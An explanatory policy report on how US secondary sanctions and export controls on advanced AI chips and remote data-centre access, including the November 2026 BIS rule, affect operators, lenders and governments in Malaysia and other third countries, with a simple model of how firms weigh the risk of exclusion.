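# How third countries respond to secondary pressure over AI chips and model access

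## What secondary pressure is

Secondary pressure is any threat to penalise a third party for dealing with a target state. A government that has already stopped its own companies from trading with the target tells companies in other countries to stop too, or lose something they need from the country making the threat. The United States has made such threats over trade with Cuba and Iran since the 1990s, and over trade with Russia since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It now uses related rules to keep Chinese firms from obtaining the most advanced computing for artificial intelligence (AI).

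Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company affected by these rules, has leased Nvidia servers in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, since February 2025. The Decoder reported in *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* that the plans also included a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which Nvidia may not sell to China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that makes data centre operators in Malaysia and several other countries apply for a US licence before they buy such chips. Two days later The Business Times reported in *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026) that lenders had stopped work on a loan for chips that ByteDance would use remotely. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, named Aolani as the borrower. Although neither Aolani nor its customer is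 American and the servers are in Malaysia, the US government can still hurt the business because the chips come from an American company and Aolani will need more of them.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions apply to people and transactions under the jurisdiction of the government that imposes them. US primary sanctions bar American banks from holding accounts for companies the Treasury Department has listed, and American exporters from selling to them. They also apply to foreigners whose deals have a US connection, most often a dollar payment through a New York bank. The government enforces them like its other laws, through investigations, fines and sometimes prosecution.

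Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned target, even if those dealings have no US connection. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out in a 2024 client note, *Impact of Recent U.S. Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions*, that a foreign bank can risk these sanctions without violating any US law. To impose a fine, Washington needs a broken law and a way to collect the money, and in these cases it may have neither. So it orders US banks and companies to stop dealing with the foreigner.

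Suppose a dealer in Istanbul sells bearings to a Russian arms factory that the US Treasury has put on its sanctions list. If the factory pays in dollars and the payment clears through New York, the Treasury can fine the dealer for involving a US bank in a forbidden transaction. If the factory pays in lira through a Turkish bank, the Treasury has no grounds for a fine, but it can still list the dealer and threaten the Turkish bank that handled the payment.

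According to Cleary Gottlieb, a December 2023 order allows two penalties against foreign banks that serve Russia's arms industry. The US government can close or restrict a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, which are accounts at US banks that let the foreign bank pay and receive dollars. Or it can put the bank on the list of Specially Designated Nationals, which freezes the bank's US assets and forbids Americans to deal with it. Primary sanctions require American banks to carry out the exclusion. The penalties can work even if the foreign bank does not accept that US law applies to it, as long as it wants something that Americans control.

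An exclusion threat is a threat to cut a firm or country off from something it needs, such as a market, currency, supplier or service. These threats work unevenly because firms differ in their exposure, which is how much they stand to lose if the government carries out the threat. A bank that relies on dollar trade finance is highly exposed, while a small lender with only local customers has almost no exposure. A firm also has to guess whether the threat is real, because officials use secondary sanctions with considerable discretion and political calculation, according to Cleary Gottlieb.

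### Losing a market and losing an input

Two US departments hold the main instruments. One is the Treasury, whose listings cut a foreign firm off from dollars and American customers. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts more than 6,000 listings under the main Russia order. About 17 per cent targeted people or companies that were neither Russian nor in Russia, mostly in China, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. That share rose from about 5 per cent in 2022 to about a third in 2025. Tariffs can serve the same purpose. In January 2026 the White House authorised tariffs on countries that supply oil to Cuba, which would affect all of a country's exporters to the United States, including those that never sold Cuba anything.

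The Commerce Department uses export controls, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. BIS decides which goods need a licence, for which destinations and for which users. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of parties to whom nobody may send US-controlled goods without a licence. A Treasury listing, by contrast, cuts off money. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six related firms to the Entity List.

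Export controls on chips apply because the goods themselves have a US connection, so lawyers do not class them as secondary sanctions. An Nvidia chip stays under US rules wherever it goes after Nvidia sells it. The foreign direct product rule extends this to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. A Malaysian company that passes such a chip to a Chinese buyer without the required licence therefore breaks US law, and BIS can fine it, much as the Treasury can fine a foreigner who breaks primary sanctions.

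In practice the two are closer than that. The only US connection may be a machine in a Taiwanese factory, with a foreign seller, buyer and contract. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States, so the penalty that matters is losing supply. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that BIS may put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US security or foreign policy interests even if it has broken no rules, and says this possibility functions as a type of "secondary sanction".

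The likeness has limits, because losing an input is a different problem from losing a market. The Istanbul dealer can compare its Russian sales with its American and dollar sales, and if it has hardly any dollar business, it may sensibly keep its Russian customers. The same comparison doesn't work for a data centre that rents out Nvidia chips, because without new chips it cannot expand for ByteDance or anybody else. Defying Washington would therefore not save its Chinese business for long.

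Losing a chip supplier also takes longer to hurt a firm than losing dollar accounts. A firm without dollar accounts is in trouble at its next payment, while a firm without a chip supplier can keep earning from its installed servers and is not in trouble until its next order. The threat of lost supply therefore probably weighs most on operators that are still building and least on those that have finished.

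Banks can shorten that delay, because a project can run out of money well before it runs out of hardware. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes lenders in South-east Asia who now want to see a US export licence before they release money for chips. They worry that a borrower that cannot get chips, or cannot keep its big Chinese tenants, will not earn enough to repay.

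Malaysia is heavily exposed in this way. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion), or 35.2 per cent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Not all of this investment depends on Chinese customers. Some of the sites host ordinary cloud services for social media and online shops, and the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor over the same period.

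### What Washington is restricting, and why

An advanced AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple multiplications at once. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) until it performs well. They then need more chips to run the model for users. US rules set their thresholds by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of calculations a chip can do per second multiplied by the precision of each one in bits.

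Remote access means using chips in a data centre over a network without possessing them. A developer in Beijing sends data and code to a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and gets a trained model back. Chinese companies turned to this after 2022, when the United States stopped them from importing the best chips, and Mustaffa describes South-east Asia as where they went to rent. Since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence for these chips even when it is outside China, as BIS (2026) restated in guidance in May, so Chinese companies could not get round the rules by buying through a foreign subsidiary. They could still rent chips in someone else's data centre, and the November 2026 rule is aimed at that gap.

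Model access is the use of an AI model through an app or programming interface, or possession of its weights. A developer can cut off a user who reaches a model through an interface, but someone who holds the weights can run and alter the model on any suitable machine. BIS introduced a control on the weights of certain models in January 2025 but never enforced it. The November 2026 rule removed that control, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

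Washington's motives are partly military and partly economic. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since October 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for building and running leading AI models, for civilian as well as military use. Chips are easier to control than ideas or engineers because only a few companies make good ones and officials can count them. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it would strengthen national security and "help protect America's lead in the AI race". A government in South-east Asia may sympathise with the security aim and still see little reason to lose investment to protect the American lead.

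The US does not ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The Decoder reports that China approved imports of more than 400,000 of these chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent that month, while the more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits. Third countries therefore face pressure over a kind of hardware that Washington has partly agreed to let companies sell directly to China, and the rules on which chips are permitted have changed more than once.

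### How a third country can respond

A third country is one that is neither imposing the restriction nor its target. Its firms, and its government, can do any of the following:

- Comply: stop the dealings that the rule forbids.
- Overcomply: also give up dealings that the rule allows, out of fear, cost or doubt.
- Evade: carry on with forbidden dealings by hidden or indirect means.
- Resist: openly refuse, or pass laws that tell firms not to obey.
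- Switch supplier: replace whatever the threatening country could withhold.

Rerouting, which means sending goods to the target through a third country, is evasion only where a rule that binds the firm forbids it. For example, a trader in a country without sanctions on Russia can lawfully buy goods that no foreign export control covers and resell them in Moscow.

Compliance is harder to distinguish from overcompliance than the list suggests. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the operator DayOne dropped its tenant Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, after the United States blacklisted it. An Entity List entry restricts the supply of US-controlled goods to the listed company, and it is not obvious that this covers renting it floor space. Malaysia's government had gone further than the Entity List. *Malaysia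 to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the national investment agency was to advise operators not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them with any service. An outsider cannot tell whether DayOne was following US law, Malaysian advice or its own caution.

The lenders are a clearer case of giving up lawful business. The News International reports that one private credit fund stepped back from a US$300 million loan to GMI Cloud for a Thai data centre that expected to serve Tencent. The November rule requires licences but does not forbid lending to an operator that may still get one. The fund may have feared a penalty or just doubted that the chips would arrive, but the data centre loses the loan either way.

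US and Singapore investigators suspect evasion in the Megaspeed affair, in which Nvidia chips allegedly ended up in China. The standard example of open resistance is the EU Blocking Statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with certain US measures on Cuba and Iran and lets them sue for the damage those measures cause.

Switching suppliers has so far been easier for the target than for third countries. According to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026), the big Chinese buyers are moving money to Chinese chipmakers. A Malaysian operator that did the same would again face US export controls. In May 2025, BIS warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips probably breaks US export rules because the chips were made with US technology.

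### Why visibility matters

Visibility is what governments and outside evaluators can learn about where AI computing is, who uses it, and what they train and test on it. AI safety work depends on it because researchers and officials cannot test or regulate a system they do not know about, even if they worry that such a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control. Computing is one of the easier things to see from outside, because a large cluster fills a building, uses as much electricity as a town, and holds chips from a few known makers.

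Each response to secondary pressure changes what an outside evaluator can see. A smuggler hides where the chips went. A Chinese developer who replaces rented servers in Johor with domestic chips at home moves the work to where foreign officials can ask far fewer questions. Compliance tends to produce records. Crowell & Moring lists the checks that BIS expects of chip exporters, including a signed certificate naming the end user and a written statement from the data centre that this user may operate there. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a similar condition on some chip sales to China, where the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. These records go first to exporters and to Washington, and an outside evaluator may never see them.

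Governments in third countries may start to collect their own information on data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports the trade minister as saying that the country is considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips.

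## The rules that reach chips and data centres abroad

The US government's power over a data centre in Johor comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. The seller of an advanced chip must determine whether the EAR cover it, where it is going, who will own it and what the owner will do with it. BIS has extended its controls in that order since 2022, first to chips shipped to China, then to chips that Chinese companies bought elsewhere, and in November 2026 to chips that Chinese companies only rent.

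### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under US law

Most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, are made in Taiwan, and BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control them. The rule covers a foreign-made chip if it was made with controlled US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them, and if it is going to a place or buyer the rule lists. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the first condition is seldom disputed. The second does little to narrow the rule for advanced AI chips, because BIS has extended the list of places to the whole world for these chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 when it repealed most of the regulation that had introduced it.

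The range of controlled goods also keeps growing. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that created eight control categories, revised eight others, and extended US jurisdiction to more goods made abroad. The categories cover chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

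A chip can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence for most destinations. Whether it needs one depends largely on its TPP, which BIS calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip does per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches if it does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Some weaker chips also fall into this category if they pack a lot of computing into a small area. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800.

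### From the buyer's address to the buyer's parent

The October 2022 controls depended on where goods were being sent, which left a route through foreign subsidiaries. A licence requirement dating from 17 November 2023 closed that route. It covers any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo. That list has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

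The Biden administration went much further in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May as the date from which companies generally had to comply. That May the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allied governments, announced that BIS would not enforce the new requirements, so companies never had to comply. But it left the rule's text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

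This made the law unclear, because the AI Diffusion Rule had also moved the November 2023 licence requirement for chips in the top category into the new worldwide section, which BIS had promised not to enforce. A Malaysian distributor with an order from a Chinese company's local subsidiary could reasonably ask whether it still needed a licence.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirements still applied to chips for companies with a headquarters or parent in D:5 or Macau. Its promise of non-enforcement had covered only other chips. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirements had been in place since 2023, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), also read them as having stayed in force throughout. On that reading, a seller who had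 relied on the pause to supply such companies without a licence had broken the law. The guidance ends by referring companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. Its one concession is that genuine data centre operators who otherwise follow the EAR may keep using and servicing the chips they have "until further notice".

### Direct sales to China

While BIS maintained this position abroad, it loosened the rule for China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government (Pillsbury, 2026). BIS implemented this in a rule published on 15 January 2026, which allowed case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which the processor can read its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. According to AMD's published figures,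 the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so the limits seem designed to include it.

Licence applicants must certify sufficient supply for the American market, third-party testing in the United States, and safeguards against unauthorised remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the exporter must confirm that no barred user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. BIS evidently expected Chinese buyers to rent out some of this computing power.

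The new policy did not extend to third countries. BIS kept its presumption of denial, in the Federal Register text, for chips re-exported to China from abroad and for buyers outside China with a Chinese parent. ByteDance can therefore hope to receive H200s in Beijing directly from the United States, but a Singapore dealer seeking to send it the same chips should expect a refusal, as should a ByteDance subsidiary seeking to install them in Malaysia. One likely reason is that the American testing only works for chips that pass through the United States.

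### The rule of November 2026

None of these measures clearly reached a Chinese company that rented computing capacity. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. On this view, the provider exports nothing because the customer receives results, not a chip.

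The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 leaves part of that opinion in place. BIS did not declare a cloud service to be an export, but the new section 744.24 controls chips according to how the data centre will use them. Under the test in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which because of an executive order says "Super Intelligence" where older rules say "artificial intelligence", anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence in some cases. They need one if they know that the chips are for a data centre, in any country, that will give companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau access to a significant volume of computing, defined as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The test depends on the customer's nationality, although some early press accounts, including Johnson's, described the data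 centres themselves as being in embargoed countries.

Two definitions in the EAR extend the section's reach. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so not asking who the tenants are doesn't protect a seller. A "transfer" includes a change in how an item is used within the same foreign country. An operator in Bangkok that bought chips to serve Thai banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company has made a transfer and needs a licence, even though no server has moved. Morrison Foerster adds that this binds whoever holds the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale.

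BIS will review these applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a user, because BIS says they do not pose the same security threat. The section also seems not to cover Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States, since those chips were never exported.

Separately, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. A sale to a Kuala Lumpur data centre that serves only Malaysian hospitals needs a licence, just as a sale to Aolani does. BIS also restored the licence requirements that applied to several groups of countries before the AI Diffusion Rule.

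The five-country requirement exempts buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore keep adding chips to its data centres while a Malaysian operator nearby waits for a licence. Section 744.24 has no such exemption. If the American company rents enough computing to a Chinese tenant, its supplier needs the same licence as any other company's supplier would.

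The rule also affects chip designers in third countries. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is a controlled AI processor unless they can show otherwise. This is meant to stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips under another description. BIS has now reduced the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips. A Singapore start-up designing a chip for another purpose may therefore find it harder to convince its Taiwanese manufacturer that the chip is not a controlled AI processor. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* warned about the earlier version that a factory might have to turn away a chip too weak to need a licence because it could not get reliable evidence of the chip's performance.

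BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November. Applying by that date is not enough, so their business depends on how fast BIS processes applications. They will also have to prepare their applications before BIS has answered any comments on what the rule means.

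### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

The table uses the speeds that Nvidia and AMD publish for each chip. The last column applies the limits of the January 2026 rule.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 | Within the limits for case-by-case sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 760 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 575 | Yes |
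| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 335 | No |

Nvidia sells the H100 in servers of eight, so 760 chips make up 95 servers, which draw about a megawatt before cooling. That is a small installation by industry standards.

Suppose a Malaysian operator owns 2,000 H100s in Johor and rents 700 of them, about 11.1 million TPP, to a Chinese AI company. Section 744.24 does not apply. If the customer asks for another 100, the total would rise to about 12.7 million, and the operator would need a licence before reassigning those chips, even though it bought them years ago. It could refuse the request and carry on as before. But if it also rents the same customer 200 chips at a site in Indonesia, it may already be above the threshold, because BIS adds together "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.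 Many cloud companies run all their sites that way, and the law firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing they rent to Chinese customers separate.

Aolani's case is much clearer, because its project is too large to bring under 12,000,000 TPP by rearranging tenants. Its lenders put a US$480 million loan on hold. Even at US$100,000 a chip, including the server and network, that loan would pay for 4,800 chips, more than six times the number of H100s needed to cross the threshold.

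The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not how much in total, so a customer who stays under it can still do serious work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, one of the best open models at the end of 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. On 750 such chips, the same run would last about five months. This estimate excludes the many experiments that come before a final run, and a developer at the frontier would not want to wait so long.

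### Who can be punished, and how

The exporter, the reseller and the data centre operator are all liable if they proceed without a licence they need. Under the 2018 act, the civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison.

BIS puts pressure on operators that no American court can reach by threatening their future supply of chips. Under the rule, an existing provider that misses the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual way to enforce a licence requirement. Continuing to rent installed chips to an existing Chinese customer involves no new export or change of use, so it is doubtful that the operator breaks any rule by doing so.

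The warning extends to governments. BIS writes that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved may face Entity List designations or temporary bans on receiving US exports. BIS's summary contains no test for distinguishing a government that tolerated evasion from one that failed to notice it. Such a test could matter to Malaysia, which had published its own advice against dealing with the blacklisted Megaspeed firms.

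A supplier can cut off a customer long before the government does. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List about seventeen months later. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held the listing back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

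That remark matters to licence applicants because case-by-case review leaves room for the same calculation. It is also unclear who will make that calculation. BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security policy staff. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened with a BIS rule before.

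### Where the text is open to argument

The uncertainty that could cost operators the most is whether their past projects broke the rules. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS made several "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would argue that it only sold a service. BIS could reply that the November 2023 requirement covers chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent, and that a cluster built to one Chinese tenant's order is for that tenant. If that reading held up, some operators could face penalties for past projects, and a new licence would not remove that liability.

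How BIS counts computing is also likely to draw comments. Its summary refers to data centres that serve "companies" from D:5 countries, while its explanation of the new section refers to access for "an entity". Three unrelated Chinese tenants with 300 H100s each would together pass 12,000,000 TPP, though none would alone.

ByteDance needs a great deal of computing power to choose videos for TikTok's users, and it trains large language models on the same kind of chip. An operator that wants to use the exemption for recommender systems therefore has to find out what its tenant is doing on the rented machines, but cloud providers ordinarily promise customers not to look. Morrison Foerster also says operators need to examine how this exemption relates to the 90-day deadline.

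### The affiliates rule and the bills in Congress

The Entity List has a similar problem with ownership. For years a listing covered only the company named, so a subsidiary with a different name could keep buying. In September 2025 BIS adopted the 50 per cent rule, also called the affiliates rule, which extends a listing to any company that listed parties own by half or more. Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade truce in which China eased its controls on rare earths.

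Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes a two-phase plan in which the suspended text returns after a year. That would have been on 10 November 2026, unless BIS extended the pause. It is unclear whether the text did return. The truce was still holding, though shakily, when Trump left for Asia on 16 November to meet Xi Jinping, which gave Washington a reason to wait. Whether the rule is in force matters to a data centre operator whose tenant is the unlisted subsidiary of a listed company.

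The US House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to bring remote access under the export control laws. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) identifies it as the Remote Access Security Act and gives the vote as 369 to 22. The November rule already does part of what the bill would do, but a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. A statute would be harder to undo, and it could also settle the argument over the 2009 opinion by giving BIS authority over access itself, including access to chips that never left the United States.

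Several related bills were pending in the Senate in mid-November. One would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they stay where they are supposed to be, which exporters' certificates cannot prove. Others would let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China, or would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Any that Congress has not enacted by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

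## How a firm weighs the threat of exclusion

A foreign firm under secondary pressure has to compare a profit it is fairly sure of with a loss it may never suffer. A first model of that choice needs four quantities:

- *g*, the profit the firm expects from the forbidden trade.
- *p*, the chance, as the firm sees it, that exclusion will follow if it carries on.
- *L*, the value of the access it would then lose, which is its exposure in money.
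- *c*, the other costs of carrying on, such as a damaged reputation or penalties at home.

The firm's expected payoff is *g* − *pL* − *c* if it carries on and zero if it stops, so it stops when *pL* + *c* exceeds *g*.

Suppose a trading company expects US$2 million from Russian customers and has US$50 million of dollar business at stake. If the Russian trade brings no added costs (*c* = 0), the company stops once it puts the chance of exclusion above 4 per cent (2/50). If its insurer and other customers make the trade US$1 million more costly, it stops above 2 per cent. With *c* at zero, a company with only US$3 million at stake carries on until the chance reaches 67 per cent, and one with less than US$2 million at stake never stops.

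The model leaves out fear. A director who would lose her job if the company lost its dollar accounts will probably stop well below 4 per cent. *c* can also be negative, because a law like the EU Blocking Statute penalises the firm for stopping.

### Selling through somebody else

The firm can also sell through an intermediary, which costs *e* in commission, freight and paperwork and lowers the chance of exclusion from *p* to *q*. This option is worth *g* − *e* − *qL* − *c*. It is better than selling directly when *e* is less than (*p* − *q*)*L*, and better than stopping when *e* + *qL* + *c* is less than *g*.

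The table assumes a profit of US$2 million, an intermediary that costs US$500,000 and cuts the chance of exclusion to a quarter, and no other costs. All the figures are invented.

| Firm | Exposure (*L*) | Stops above, without an intermediary | Starts using an intermediary above | Stops above, with an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly founded trader | US$0.5 million | Never | Never | Never |
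| Regional distributor | US$50 million | 4% | 1.3% | 12% |
| Multinational | US$5 billion | 0.04% | 0.013% | 0.12% |

With an intermediary, the distributor will tolerate three times the risk. If a government raised *p* from 1 to 10 per cent, the distributor's direct sales would end, but the goods would keep arriving through the intermediary. If officials never learn to trace sales through the intermediary, and *q* stays at 1 per cent however hard they pursue direct sellers, the distributor never stops selling.

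Using an intermediary to evade sanctions can cost very little. In 2012, Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira, which Iranians used to buy gold, then not covered by international sanctions. When this drew bad publicity, the trade moved to Dubai. The political scientist Bryan Early, in *Busted Sanctions*, describes couriers who flew there with gold in their hand luggage, because customs rules let each visitor bring in up to 50 kilograms. That much gold was worth about US$2.6 million, so the air fare was negligible by comparison. Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from US$7 million in July to US$1.9 billion in August. The United States then passed sanctions on the precious metals trade with Iran, which curbed Turkey's part in the scheme.

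### How often Washington carries out the threat

A firm's best evidence about *p* is what has happened to other firms. Published counts of secondary sanctions differ roughly tenfold, mostly because analysts disagree about what qualifies as one.

The narrow count comes from *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It includes only penalties for ordinary business with no US connection and leaves out foreigners listed for giving a sanctioned party "material support". It finds 25 such penalties before Donald Trump first took office and 104 during his first term, including 2 in 2018, 13 in 2019 and 78 in 2020. Congress authorised secondary sanctions on investment in Iranian energy in 1996, but successive governments waived them until 2010.

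Timofeev (2025), in *U.S. Enforcement of Economic Sanctions*, uses a broader count and finds 976 companies penalised for dealings with Russia between February 2022 and January 2025: 97 in 2022, 264 in 2023, 475 in 2024 and 140 in the Biden administration's last weeks. Of these, 283 were in China, 125 in the United Arab Emirates and 118 in Turkey. Timofeev heads a Moscow think tank, but his total is close to the roughly 1,000 that the CSIS figures imply.

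Iran later became the main target. According to CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), the Trump administration listed 470 non-Iranians under its Iran powers in 2025. The same review shows that additions to the Entity List, which is used for export controls, fell from 523 in 2024 to 183 in 2025. Penalties on foreign banks for purely foreign dealings are rare under any programme. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kunlun Bank in China and Elaf Bank in Iraq* (2012) announced two early ones. The first listing under the December 2023 order on banks that serve Russia's arms industry came only in January 2025, against Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan. A commentary on the announcement, *Treasury Disrupts Russia's Sanctions Evasion Schemes*, puts the listing among a "very small handful" of such cases.

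None of these counts gives *p*, because nobody knows how many firms did the same thing without being listed. Timofeev says this about his own data. If 5,000 foreign firms were supplying Russia with forbidden goods in 2024, the 475 listings imply a nearly 10 per cent chance of being listed, and the distributor in the table should have stopped selling directly. If there were 50,000, the chance was under 1 per cent, and it could have kept selling directly. The chance equals the distributor's 4 per cent threshold at about 12,000 firms.

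A firm may find the trade worthwhile even if it expects to be sanctioned eventually. Timofeev cites two Indian companies that made more than 1,500 and more than 800 deliveries to Russia, respectively, before Washington sanctioned them.

The US Treasury can also fine a firm for a breach with a US connection, even an unintentional one, up to US$377,700 per violation in most cases, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025). Because the limit applies to each violation, a bank that has cleared thousands of dollar payments can owe far more than a trader that has made three deliveries. Timofeev's database lists 293 Treasury fines from 2009 to 2025, and the 71 foreign parties fined paid US$7.0 billion of the US$7.3 billion total. The average fine came more than six years after the violation. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a loss six years away weighs a little over half as much as the same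 loss today.

The listed companies are mostly small. Timofeev found no large multinational among the 976, and 60 per cent had no website, which suggests that they were set up for this trade. He concludes that the threat deters big companies but not small ones, as the table would predict. But big companies may be missing because Washington is reluctant to list them, since listing a large bank or manufacturer would also hurt American customers and investors. The counts are consistent with either explanation. CNAS does support the deterrence explanation for Europe, where it attributes the small number of penalties to high compliance by firms that need dollar clearing.

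### What moves each term

Officials can raise *p* without punishing anyone. Washington Examiner's *Treasury threatens foreign banks aiding Iran with 'Economic Fury' sanctions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Treasury put foreign banks that helped Iran "on notice" by letter and public warning. Officials can also widen the rule, which raises *p* for many dealings at once. Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) describes an August order that exposes foreigners to sanctions for operating in Iran's construction, mining, manufacturing or textile sectors. A vague rule also raises *p* for dealings that are still lawful, which is one reason firms give them up.

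Private companies affect *p* too. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed long before BIS did, so a cloud company has to estimate what both its supplier and Washington will do.

*L* depends on how easily the firm can replace what it loses, and it is far from proportional to the share of supply lost. In the standard economic formula for substitution between suppliers, with a moderate elasticity of two, losing the suppliers of 85 per cent of an input makes it about 7 times as expensive, and losing the suppliers of 95 per cent makes it 20 times as expensive. Whether the firm buys from the sanctioning countries or sells to them also matters. After 2022, firms in neutral countries cut their exports to Russia if they sold to the sanctioning countries, but increased them if they only bought inputs from those countries, according to CUHK Business School's *Why some firms comply with sanctions but others don’t*.

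*g* depends on what other firms decide. When large suppliers leave a market, those that stay can charge more, so each firm that complies gives the remaining firms more reason to keep selling there.

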